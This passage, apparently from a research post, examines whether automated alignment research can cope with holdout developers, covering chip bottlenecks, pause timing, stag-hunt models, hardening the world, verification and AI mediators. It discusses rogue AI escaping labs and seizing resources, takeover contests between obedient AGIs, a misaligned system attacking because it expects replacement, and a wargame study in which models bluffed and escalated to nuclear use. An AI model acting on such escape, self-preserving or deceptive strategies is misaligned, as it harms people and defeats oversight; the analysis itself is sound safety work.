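The argument is weaker if only a few developers can build dangerous AI. A developer without the necessary chips is not a holdout, even if it ignores every alignment method. The most advanced chips depend on a handful of companies, including TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which supplies machines used to make them. One government could regulate several of the leading AI developers at once. The remaining international problem might then be mostly between the United States and China, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* includes the view that those two would be enough to begin with.

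Some likely participants have already found common ground. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Mowshowitz noted that the only conspicuous absence was xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. But the argument is about exactly this situation, in which one company does not take part.

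The list of capable developers also gets longer. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues from 2024 that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a leader stops and algorithms keep improving at this rate, a developer with a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power catches up after

8 × log₂(1 / *f*) months.

A developer with 10% of the leader's computing power needs about 27 months, and one with 1% needs about 53 months. The estimate's 95% confidence interval for the halving time is five to fourteen months, so the developer with 10% could take from 17 to 47 months. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because there would be less research and fewer chips for experiments. Automated AI research could speed up that improvement.

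The same trend makes dangerous AI affordable to more developers. If the first dangerous system takes $10 billion of computing power to train, training an equivalent one 53 months later would take about $100 million at constant chip prices. If the weights were published, others wouldn't have to pay for training at all.

Some companies have an interest in keeping capable models widely available. In the same summer as the employees' letter, more than 50 companies signed a letter arguing that open-weight models are essential to American leadership in AI (described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*). Their reasons are commercial and political, but the more freely powerful models circulate, the less likely it is that a small group of negotiators can solve the coordination problem.

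A short list therefore makes coordination easier for perhaps a few years. This is a reason to be less pessimistic about negotiating, and to start before the list grows.

### Whether later negotiators would do better

Postponing an agreement can still be sensible if later negotiators will be in a better position. Political will may change sharply as AI affects more people's lives and as evidence of danger accumulates. Negotiators may also have better tools, including AI that helps them verify an agreement. If governments can restrain development only for a limited time, they should save that restraint for when it helps most.

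Carlsmith calls the best time to pause a "sweet spot", when AI systems can contribute enormously to safety but can't yet overpower humanity. A pause then gives much more capable researchers time to work. One commenter quoted by Mowshowitz used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause at GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have changed nothing. After seeing how much AI agents speed up the best researchers, the commenter now thinks an extra six months might decide the outcome.

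Critics reply that the sweet spot is also a dangerous place to stop, because the systems there are close to being able to overpower people and can rapidly build more capable successors. The sweet spot may be hard to recognise, and developers may pass through it in weeks. Carlsmith acknowledges much of this. He writes that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who plans to race "to the brink of destruction" and brake at the last second, partly because the race itself builds momentum. He also doubts that the amount of restraint available is fixed, since early efforts might make later ones easier by giving governments practice, building alliances and setting up the necessary equipment.

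Waiting also makes it less likely that agreement among a few developers will be enough. Later negotiators may have better evidence and tools, but they will probably face more holdouts. Whether they are better off depends on how quickly the evidence and tools improve compared with how quickly the number of holdouts grows.

The employees' letter avoids part of this dilemma by separating preparation from action. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but leaves open when anyone should use them. Nate Soares of MIRI considered the letter too mild. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, the authorities would close it immediately. Even someone who thinks it is too early to slow down has good reason to support the preparation, because inspectors and verification equipment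 take time to get ready.

### An incomplete plan or a harmful one

Critics often argue both that automated alignment research is an incomplete plan and that pursuing it makes coordination less likely. Adding coordination work would address the first problem but might not be enough to address the second.

The leading companies have largely conceded that research is not enough. In June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development to let safety and alignment keep pace, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. By September, Pachocki believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

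Carlsmith lists several ways the plan might do harm. It could give companies an excuse to build dangerous systems, make people complacent about the work left for humans, or draw attention and money away from restraint. He answers the first worry by saying that people should judge whether an idea works separately from how others might misuse it. He also thinks automated research deserves a substantial share of the effort, so working on it isn't a distraction. These are good reasons to do the research, but they don't settle whether doing it makes an agreement less likely.

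In an earlier essay, Dickens made the more specific accusation that companies publish plans for using AI to align AI without saying that the plans are frighteningly risky and that they would prefer a coordinated slowdown. The essay argued that this omission leads the public and governments to take the danger less seriously, and that careful developers then feel forced to continue because nobody else will stop. Dickens wanted every such plan to begin with a warning and an offer to support global regulation.

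Company leaders have since said some of this in public. The signatories of the July letter included Jan Leike, who had helped lead the Superalignment team, Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Hubinger and Carlsmith signed too. So working on automated alignment doesn't stop people from supporting coordination. But the signatories made up only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to an estimate based on LinkedIn staff numbers. They also asked for the ability to slow down, which is a much smaller commitment for a company than slowing down.

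Companies might not be more willing to stop if they had no research plan to point to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and reports that laboratories and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone. Those pressures don't come from alignment research. A hopeful research plan may make them easier to give in to, but nobody has measured by how much.

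Making a discovery could damage an agreement more than hoping for one. Carlsmith argues that AI competition may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes.

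Suppose the leading country values a world order under its own control at 100, a shared one at 75, one under its competitor's control at 50, and extinction at 0. If the competitor rushes, the leader can expect 50 from rushing too and winning, but only 20 from holding back. If the competitor holds back, the leader can expect 50 from rushing and 67.5 from also holding back. An agreement to wait can therefore be stable, provided each side trusts the other.

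Suppose the leader's automated researchers find a method that cuts the risk from its own superintelligence from 50% to 20%. Rushing is then worth 80 to the leader, which is more than holding back is worth, even if the competitor keeps its promise and the shared risk falls from 10% to zero. The leader breaks the agreement, and the world faces a 20% risk of extinction instead of 10% or less. A method that cut the leader's risk to 1% would probably leave everyone safer, despite the broken agreement. But before the discovery, neither country knows how good the method will be or which of them will find it, so both have more reason to accept binding limits than the country that finds it will have afterwards.

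## The reply that aligned AI can protect the world without one decisive act

A developer that has aligned its own AI can use it to make its rivals' failures less dangerous, without overpowering them or waiting for them to sign an agreement. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, makes this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided. In his view, aligned AI can shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and by consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might use to grow explosively. He thinks these uses can greatly reduce the risk even though "no particular act needs to be pivotal".

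The critics of automated research assume that a single holdout can be enough to cause a catastrophe. In his reply, Christiano allows for holdouts and aims to make such a catastrophe much less likely.

### Research, warnings and free energy

Christiano covers all three routes in one sentence, but each has a fairly clear mechanism.

He expects AI systems to start contributing to research, by suggesting ideas, spotting problems with them and proposing changes, well before any system is catastrophically dangerous. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, he thinks it will greatly speed up alignment research too. Developers could then use each aligned generation to work out how to align the next. Alignment results don't make a developer's AI safer unless the developer uses them, so research protects the world from holdouts mainly by making alignment methods easier to adopt. A competitor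 that rejects a method that reduces a model's performance by 30% might accept one that reduces it by 1%. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of alignment, doubts that alignment research will speed up along with capabilities research, because it may be much easier to specify goals formally, and so to produce training data, for capabilities research.

Researchers could use aligned AI to study what a misaligned one would do, then demonstrate to officials and competitors a system that exploits security holes or manipulates its supervisors. This might persuade a careless developer to change its training, or a government to step in. But Christiano himself expects no strong consensus about catastrophic AI until it already poses a serious risk every year, and thinks the world may respond "in a totally unproductive way" even then. In 2019 he was "50-50" on whether humanity would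 rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and Covid-19 lowered his confidence. A developer might also believe the demonstration but continue because it expects a competitor to go ahead anyway.

"Free energy", a metaphor from physics, here means the opportunities that a new AI could exploit to gain money, computers and influence, such as badly protected servers, mispriced shares and well-paid work that nobody has automated. In a world with no other advanced AI, a rogue system (one that has escaped its developer's control and is seeking power) could exploit these quickly and use the gains to grow. If aligned systems already protect the servers, trade the shares and do the work, the rogue system has much less left to exploit.

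Suppose, for illustration, that a rogue AI starts with 1% of the resources that all AI systems control, and that aligned systems hold the other 99% and increase their resources by 5% a month. If the rogue doubles its resources every month, it catches up in just over seven months. If competition from the aligned systems holds its growth to 10% a month, catching up takes more than eight years, which would give people much longer to notice it and shut it down. The extra time would help little, however, if the rogue can attack successfully while it is still small.

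Carlsmith also lists eating free energy among the uses of safe AI, but doubts that it is the best focus for safety efforts. Companies have commercial reasons to do much of it anyway.

This reply depends on AI improving gradually. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned AI were already running on a server farm. But he thinks that by the time an AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker systems will have been around for a while and will have either transformed human research or killed people in "more boring ways". So he doesn't expect the first overwhelmingly powerful AI to appear in a world like today's.

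Christiano also objects to how much power a laboratory would need to carry out a pivotal act. A company able to restrict everybody's computers could dictate a new world order, and governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard a secret takeover would be and how strongly states would react. Critch had already argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that the philosophy of pivotal acts harms the institutions that adopt it. Christiano accepts that persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives survival.

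### Hardening the world

Carlsmith's list of protections is longer and more practical. AI could find and fix weaknesses in software, making it harder for a rogue system to copy itself out of a laboratory or take over other people's computers. It could also monitor for rogue activity. Developers could build tools that detect and block AI attempts to manipulate people. AI could also help counter biological attacks through cheap rapid tests, better disease surveillance and protective equipment, faster vaccine development, and far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light can disinfect the air in occupied rooms.

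Companies, governments and individuals could make these improvements separately, as in Critch's pivotal processes. Carlsmith suggests calling this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". None of the improvements has to be dramatic, and the plan can still work if one fails. But it is difficult to tell when enough of them are in place.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is optimistic about the software part. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he argues that much software is insecure for financial reasons. A company earns more from a new feature than from fixing a hole that nobody has found, and if somebody does find it, other people are often the ones harmed. If AI makes programming almost free, companies can do both. AI could also help with formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. Small organisations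 such as hospitals and city halls, which can't afford security staff around the clock, could have AI agents install updates and watch their networks.

Barak therefore expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, though attackers may adopt it sooner and have the advantage for a while. He is less sure about biology. A vaccine has to be manufactured and administered, while a software patch can reach millions of computers in a day. Attackers also face physical obstacles, since they must obtain materials, produce a weapon and distribute it undetected. Barak recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and building up defences against pandemics, which would also help against natural diseases. He thinks that AI models' refusals to give dangerous advice only delay attackers while this work is done, because open models keep improving.

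Hardening the world also has its own adoption problem, because the owners of grids, hospitals and old servers have to install the defences, and there are far more of them than there are AI developers. A reader of *Planning for extreme AI risks* thought that a developer would find it hard to establish itself in markets such as software for electricity grids. The same reader expected somebody to "no doubt" suggest the much worse idea of having a controlled hacking agent publicly bring down one company to frighten similar companies into buying the new security tools. But a grid operator gains directly from better security, while a developer that adopts an alignment method may simply lose speed.

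Better security could also protect dangerous AI projects. Carlsmith mentions proposals in which countries deter each other from pursuing such projects by threatening to sabotage them with cyberattacks. If AI made well-run computer systems almost impossible to break into, a holdout's data centre would be safe from these attacks too.

### Kosoy's "AI defense system"

Kosoy shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", because it brings in many assumptions and tends to start unproductive political arguments. Kosoy prefers to talk about an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI, which could be a single project or a large collection of measures. In either case, alignment research has to deliver an aligned AI capable enough to use in the defence, because even a perfectly obedient system would not be enough if it were too weak to stop an unaligned one.

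Kosoy is less confident than Christiano that defenders will get gradual warning. If AI improves very suddenly, one developer may have a transformative system before anyone else is close, and that system's actions will decide the future whether or not anyone planned for them to be pivotal.

A simple model shows how smooth progress could turn sudden. Christiano has described AI progress as a hyperbola, a curve that rises smoothly but reaches infinity on a finite date. If capability *x* grows at a rate of *x*²/*a*, the time left until that date is *a*/*x*. Kosoy suggests that AI built specifically to improve itself could follow a second hyperbola, which starts lower and climbs more steeply. The growth rate jumps when the new curve overtakes the old one, though capability itself doesn't. If five years remained on the old curve at that point, and *a* is ten times smaller on the new one, only six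 months remain. Defenders who planned around the old curve would lose nine-tenths of their time without warning. Nobody knows whether such a second curve exists, and the model is only an argument that gradual progress so far doesn't guarantee gradual progress later.

### Magma and the international agency

Karnofsky's scenario also describes how a defence of this kind might develop. In it, a careful company called Magma has a short lead over its competitors, and an international AI agency tracks advanced projects and tries to stop dangerous ones. The agency could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body created by treaty. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and the agency are competent, mean well and trust each other, which he admits is a rosy starting point.

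At first, neither Magma nor the agency has powerful AI it can trust. Magma concentrates on aligning its systems and protecting them from theft. It may also merge with competitors or let them hold shares in Magma, so that they lose less if Magma wins. It shares safety information selectively. The agency monitors other projects and presses them to take similar care, endorsing those that do and publicly criticizing those that don't.

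The next phase begins when Magma has AI that is very powerful and reliably aligned, while careless developers are still a threat. Magma deploys its systems widely to find and repair security holes, search data for traces of misaligned AI, compete with unsafe systems for customers and money, and help align their own successors. The agency uses them to check whether developers are following safety rules, and may be able to reserve the best products for countries that accept its inspections. If all goes well, customers prefer the safe systems, the income pays for better ones, and the careful developers' combined lead grows. Eventually the danger from misaligned AI becomes very low everywhere, although people could still use aligned AI to seize power.

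Karnofsky gives several reasons why this may fail. Alignment methods may stop working on more capable systems, or dangerous developers may invest more and pull ahead. Attack may also be so much easier than defence that a few unsafe systems can cause a catastrophe even when safe ones have several times their resources.

If the defences look inadequate, the agency would recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI development around the world. They could use threats of military intervention, cyberattacks and new technologies that Magma's AI had invented for surveillance or war. Karnofsky even considers letting Magma deploy a system that might be catastrophically misaligned, if others would otherwise deploy something worse. He calls this a true last resort, and warns that any developer will be biased towards thinking the world is safer if it goes first.

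This last resort is very close to a pivotal act, because a leading developer uses powerful AI to help stop everyone else, by force if necessary. In Karnofsky's version, governments make the decision and peaceful measures come first, so it should look less like a private company's coup. But a country that refuses to comply would face much the same threat either way, and Yudkowsky's questions about enforcement apply to both.

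If the agency waits until the defences have visibly failed, it might also be too late to suppress dangerous projects. By then there could be more of them, with better weapons. Karnofsky warns that a government that hears how dangerous AI has become may decide to build its own quickly. The agency would therefore have to prepare for suppression while it still hoped that defence would be enough.

### Conditions that favour attackers

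Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* has the clearest account of when defence would fail. Tyre argues that it depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, whether being smarter counts for more than having more resources, and how few resources an attacker needs to prepare.

Tyre imagines two AIs fighting with fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other with 150. If the weaker AI can win by having twice as many drones, humanity's existing factories, money and computers are a real defence. If it would need a thousand times as many, those resources hardly matter, and an AI only slightly smarter than the defenders' could be lethal.

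A ban is easier to enforce when a weapon is expensive to make. There is little direct defence against a nuclear strike, but only about nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because uranium is scarce and the process is complicated. If anyone could make a nuclear explosion with household materials, no treaty would prevent it. Tyre concludes that a pre-emptive act is needed if somebody can cheaply or quietly develop and use a weapon that favours either the attacker or the smarter side.

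An attacker has to find only one such weapon. Suppose there are ten independent ways to attack, and the defences against each have a 95% chance of being sound. An attacker who picks one at random succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker who can find the weak points before choosing succeeds 40% of the time, which is the chance that at least one defence is unsound. Even if everything favours defenders when advanced AI first arrives, the next generation of AI may invent new weapons within months, and defenders would have to counter those too.

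One of Tyre's readers objected that attackers with a choice of weapons don't always win real wars. Russia could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to overrun it. German submarines almost cut off Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost. Tyre was unsure how to answer, but suggested that historical attackers usually want to take things from their victims rather than annihilate them. If Russia had wanted only to destroy Ukraine, nuclear weapons would have been enough. There may also be a selection effect, since people don't start or prolong wars when one side has an overwhelming advantage. The reader's examples are good evidence for the objection, but none of the attackers in them was much more intelligent than the defenders.

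Barak has a partial answer to the worry about intelligence. If intelligence increases with computing power, and responsible developers have most of the computing power, they can run smarter systems, and more of them. This could give defenders the advantage in many situations. The answer is weaker if a holdout finds a much more efficient way to train AI, or gets ahead because it avoids the alignment tax.

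Early attackers may also be weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) argues that a misaligned system that expects its developer to replace it may attack despite poor odds, because waiting means certain defeat. The essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about models that developers replace every few months. Failed attempts would warn people while they could still improve their defences. If nobody improved them, the risk would accumulate with each attempt. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, have a 63% chance of producing at least one successful attack.

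Steven Byrnes, who researches AGI safety, is more worried about the period before the defences exist. According to the summary in Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Byrnes focuses on an all-out attack by a misaligned AGI before people have fully hardened society and its computer networks, especially one that triggers a nuclear war. Christiano's reply is weakest against such an attack, because Carlsmith's measures would take years to install everywhere, while an attacker could use weapons governments already have. Threats of retaliation would not deter a system that doesn't care whether people survive.

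Herd considers such an attack less likely, expecting that developers will mostly succeed in making AI follow instructions and that the first people in charge of it will avoid an apocalypse. That may be right about the first few developers, but it does not rule out the danger from holdouts, whose systems may not follow instructions at all.

### Herd's contest between obedient AIs

Herd's own argument assumes that people fully succeed in making AGI obey its owners, and that progress is fairly slow, so no early AGI can melt the world's GPUs with nanobots. To stop competitors, an owner would have to sabotage their software and keep watch for new projects, which could fail or escalate into nuclear war. Many owners would not dare to try, so AGI that can improve itself spreads to more and more people.

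Sooner or later, an owner might order an AGI to hide, build robot factories underground or in space, make itself more intelligent, and take over once it has a weapon that works. Better network security would not help much, since the AGI could do most of this outside everyone else's networks. An owner who prefers peace still has to worry that somebody else has already given the order. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

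The risk of such an attack rises with the number of owners. If each owner has a 1% chance per year of ordering one, the chance that at least one does so is about 5% a year with five owners and almost 40% with fifty. The 1% figure is invented, but the calculation illustrates why Herd thinks a handful of governments might survive for some time. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the world has so far avoided nuclear war.

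A reader replied that the argument contradicts itself. If the first attack wins, the same capabilities would have let a well-meaning owner carry out a pivotal act earlier. If a pivotal act is too difficult, an attacker can't win permanently either, because it can't stop others from building a new AGI and displacing it.

Herd agreed that the same capabilities make both possible, but said a successful act can still be difficult, bloody and dangerous. Decent people would put it off to avoid risking mass deaths. Someone more selfish would hesitate less, so the worst owner is likely to move first. Even a well-meaning owner who waited might have to do something much bloodier later.

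This answer is partly convincing. Winning by killing or crippling everyone else is easier than stopping all rivals while keeping people safe, so an attack can be feasible when an acceptable pivotal act is not. But the reader is right that the two usually become possible at about the same time. After the discussion, Herd revised the prediction for a different reason. It now seemed to Herd that the danger of letting AGI spread was so obvious that the first groups to control it would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before it spread. Herd hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little violence as possible and share the benefits.

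Universal adoption of an alignment method would not prevent this contest, because every AI in it does what its owner intends. Christiano's three routes are about unaligned AI and don't deal directly with the contest. Hardening the world would help against both unaligned AI and people who attack with aligned AI, provided the defences worked against an AI as capable as the defenders' own.

### Patching against attacking in October 2026

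A recent emergency is a small test of Barak's optimism about software. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released fixes for two flaws known together as PHP2Shell. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, reports that the flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in and were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

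Researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but maintainers left them alone because nobody could exploit them, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). That changed in early August 2026, when the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop an attack that gives an outsider control of a PHP server. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes about ten weeks of secret repairs, in which a small group modified roughly 200 files and wrote more than 10,000 lines of new code. The secret came out the day before the release, when the flaws' catalogue numbers started appearing on forums. Calif then accidentally published a video of its own attack.

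Some attackers started even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the fixes came out, when many servers still ran outdated versions.

The defenders nevertheless seem to have succeeded initially. Whittaker writes that they largely averted a wave of mass hacks, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives a similar account. According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), OpenAI sees the case as one where frontier AI found a serious flaw before attackers did. By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted.

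Luck played a part. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote in the second week that attackers had hit decoy servers, but there was no evidence yet of a real breach. The publicly available attack programs didn't seem to work, because the flaws are very hard to exploit. Only Calif and another security firm, Trail of Bits, apparently had working versions, and neither had released one. Sanabria expected someone else to build one eventually. Old routers, storage devices and office equipment also run PHP, and many of their owners will probably never update them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported a further flaw within days, which had no emergency fix.

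The defenders also had ten weeks because the people who found the attack told the maintainers. If a holdout's AI had found it first, the attacker would have had those ten weeks. The case is therefore modest evidence that careful developers with the best AI can find and repair flaws before others use them. It can't show what would happen if the attackers had the better AI, wanted to destroy as much as possible, or used a weapon that no software update can stop.

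### How strong the defence has to be

Christiano's reply works only if defenders have enough extra resources to offset any advantage attackers have. Suppose defenders must use *x* units of computing power, money or labour to counter each unit an attacker uses, and holdouts control a share *s* of the total. Defence succeeds if (1 − *s*)/*s* is greater than *x*, so the holdouts' share must be below 1/(1 + *x*).

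| Units needed to counter one unit of attack | Holdouts' share must be below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

If eight of ten equally large developers adopt an alignment method and put all their resources into defence, they can only just defend against the other two when defence takes four times the resources of attack. In practice they would spend most of their resources on other things, so they could cope only if the ratio were lower. If defence takes a thousand times the resources of attack, even a very small developer that doesn't adopt the method is too much to defend against, and defence can't replace stopping it.

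The relevant *x* is the highest among all the attacks that could cause a global catastrophe, because a capable attacker will look for it. Defence may be cheap in cybersecurity and still fail in biology. Defenders also need to have their measures in place before the attack, and to keep up as each generation of AI makes new weapons possible. An expensive, easily detected weapon could be an exception, since governments might manage to ban it even if nobody could defend against it. The reply would fail if attackers could secretly build a cheap weapon that defenders couldn't afford to counter, even if every other defence worked.

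## The reply that AI can help developers and states reach agreement

If nobody can defend against a holdout's AI, somebody has to persuade or force the holdout to stop. Supporters of automated research reply that the AI labour that solves alignment could also work on this problem. Christiano wants aligned AI to help design, negotiate and enforce agreements between laboratories. Carlsmith suggests that AI could forecast what will happen if a company trains or releases a given system, which might make the company's leaders more careful. He also suggests that it could negotiate, look for deals that suit both sides, and design commitments that outsiders can check. It could also help build monitoring equipment and, in extreme cases, cyberweapons for shutting down dangerous projects.

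Carlsmith singles out forecasting because developers can eventually check forecasts against what happens. They can use the results to train a forecasting system and to decide how far to trust it. A global catastrophe would come too late to provide this feedback, so developers would have to judge the system by its forecasts of smaller events.

Carlsmith also thinks restraint is harder to automate than alignment research because it depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. Christiano is less worried about time. He argues that if AI is doing most of the thinking, a century's worth of thought might fit into two years. This is his answer to sceptics who ask how a world that had failed to prepare for dangerous technology by 2045 could be ready by 2047. The extra thinking could help people draft a treaty, but they would still have to read it, argue about it and ratify it.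 *Habermolt* (2026) describes the same bottleneck in public deliberation, where an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions but participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. Governments could avoid the bottleneck by letting AI negotiate for them, but they would then have to trust it with their most important decisions.

### Experiments with AI mediators

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediators in 164 simulated disputes over a basketball jersey. A human participant played the seller, and GPT-4o played a buyer who believed the seller had sent the wrong jersey. Each had posted a bad review of the other, and they had to settle the refund, the reviews and the apologies. Some pairs had no mediator, some had an untrained human mediator recruited online, and some had an AI mediator built from two GPT-5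 models, one to decide when to step in and one to write the messages.

Somebody walked out of 47.3% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Sellers who walked out lost any chance of a bonus of up to $3, yet more than half of all disputes ended without a deal.

The AI did change how the conversations went. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. After its messages, sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another language model scored the emotions, and its ratings matched people's moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear. When the two sides had different priorities, so that both could gain from a trade, disputes mediated by the AI also tended to end with higher combined scores than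 those mediated by humans, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The experiment therefore gives some evidence that AI can find better deals, but not that it gets more people to accept a deal. The mediators could also see how much each side cared about each issue, which rival governments would try to hide. But the AI models were more than a year old by the end of 2026, and newer ones might do better.

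AI has done well at helping people find common ground when they have less to lose than developers and states do. The Habermas Machine, developed at Google DeepMind, reads people's written opinions on a contentious question and drafts statements that the whole group might endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to Positive News' *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground*. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the process also left groups less divided than before. But endorsing a statement doesn't oblige anyone to give up a weapon or a lead. Other experiments also differ greatly from diplomacy. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), for instance, 38 students prepared for an imaginary argument with a roommate about chores, guests and quiet hours.

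AI can also work for only one side. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu et al. (2026) set up three-person bargaining games in which players had an AI adviser, a coach that commented on their own offers, or a delegate. Governments will probably want such help at least as much as they want a neutral mediator. In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy, told a Moscow conference that he uses AI to analyse drafts of a peace deal with Ukraine, according to 24 Канал's *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026). He gave the example of asking how the agreement could better reflect Russia's position. If both sides use AI this way, each may argue its position better without the two getting any closer to agreement.

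The most worrying results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a wargame study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both models publicly declared an intention and privately chose an action that could differ from it. The models bluffed without prompting. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose accommodation or withdrawal. One model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline.

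A race to build superintelligence would put leaders under a similar deadline, so Payne's findings give them a reason to be careful about taking strategic advice from AI. The findings are weaker evidence about AI mediators, because Payne cast the models as opponents in a contest that one of them would win. A model instructed to find a compromise might behave very differently.

### Commitments that others can check

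Rivals who reach an agreement still need a way to detect cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives inspectors of declared computing power two tasks. They have to confirm that a data centre produced its models and their outputs as its owner claims, and that the models, data and code meet the agreement's requirements. Security features built into AI chips could help by recording what each chip has done, though owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres could often substitute for them.

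AI labour could speed up the development of better equipment. This is an engineering problem, and each side could have its own experts attack a prototype before relying on it.

Research on algorithms is much harder to verify than data centres because it leaves fewer physical traces. Carlsmith points out that the United States might be confident that China was not building new data centres and still be unable to rule out a secret programme on hidden chips. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years despite an international ban that had no effective verification. If neither country can rule out secret research by the other, each has a reason to continue its own, and the race goes on even without new data centres. States could use AI to look for this research too, but Carlsmith thinks that surveillance thorough enough to find every illicit project would be very frightening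 in itself.

Countries also need a way to approve new systems if they want development to resume, which Carlsmith calls "greenlighting". Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to competitors. But an international regulator might employ people from rival states, so each government would expect its secrets to leak to the others' hidden projects.

An AI inspector might help here, because it could examine the confidential material, report only whether the new system met the standard, and then be erased, which is not possible with a human inspector. But each country would suspect an inspector that the other had built, so before using one they would have to agree on how to tell whether an AI is aligned. A developer that solves alignment therefore has to convince its rivals' experts, as well as its own, that its AI is aligned, even if it only wants to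 use that AI as an inspector.

### A narrow range of useful and controllable AI

AI would have to become good enough to help negotiators while people could still control it. Carlsmith calls this range of capability the "sweet spot", and better precautions against a takeover would widen it. The range might also differ between tasks. If AI becomes useful to negotiators before it can do alignment research, an agreement could come first and give the researchers more time.

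Carlsmith accepts that the sweet spot might not exist. AI could become capable of taking over before it is much help, or at about the same time. This seems especially plausible for diplomacy, because an AI that understands what leaders want and can persuade them to compromise has some of the skills it would need to manipulate them.

The sweet spot could also be very short. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast of the arrival of superintelligence, describes an AI that makes research on algorithms 70 times faster. At that speed, two years of ordinary progress in algorithms would take about ten days, which is hardly enough time for human negotiators to arrange a summit.

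This is part of the broader objection that the same AI labour also speeds up the race. Suppose an agreement would take 24 months to negotiate and dangerous AI is 30 months away, which leaves six months to spare. If AI halves the negotiating time but makes capabilities research three times faster, the agreement takes 12 months and dangerous AI arrives after 10, two months before the agreement is reached.

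Carlsmith worries that the abilities needed for safety work may arrive much later than those needed to build more capable AI. The evidence so far weakly supports this. OpenAI's agents already do more work than its human researchers, while Hale and Gratch could not show that an AI mediator resolves more disputes.

Developers could stay in the sweet spot longer by pausing there, but a long pause requires the agreement that AI is supposed to help them reach. A leading developer could avoid this problem by pausing alone for a few weeks, or rivals could start with a small agreement and use the extra time to negotiate a larger one.

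### Two countries, before and after alignment

A good mediator and reliable inspections are of limited use if a country would rather break the agreement. In Carlsmith's two-country example, before any breakthrough, the risk is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. With those starting risks, a new safety method can break an agreement to wait, whether it makes only the leader's AI safer or both countries share it.

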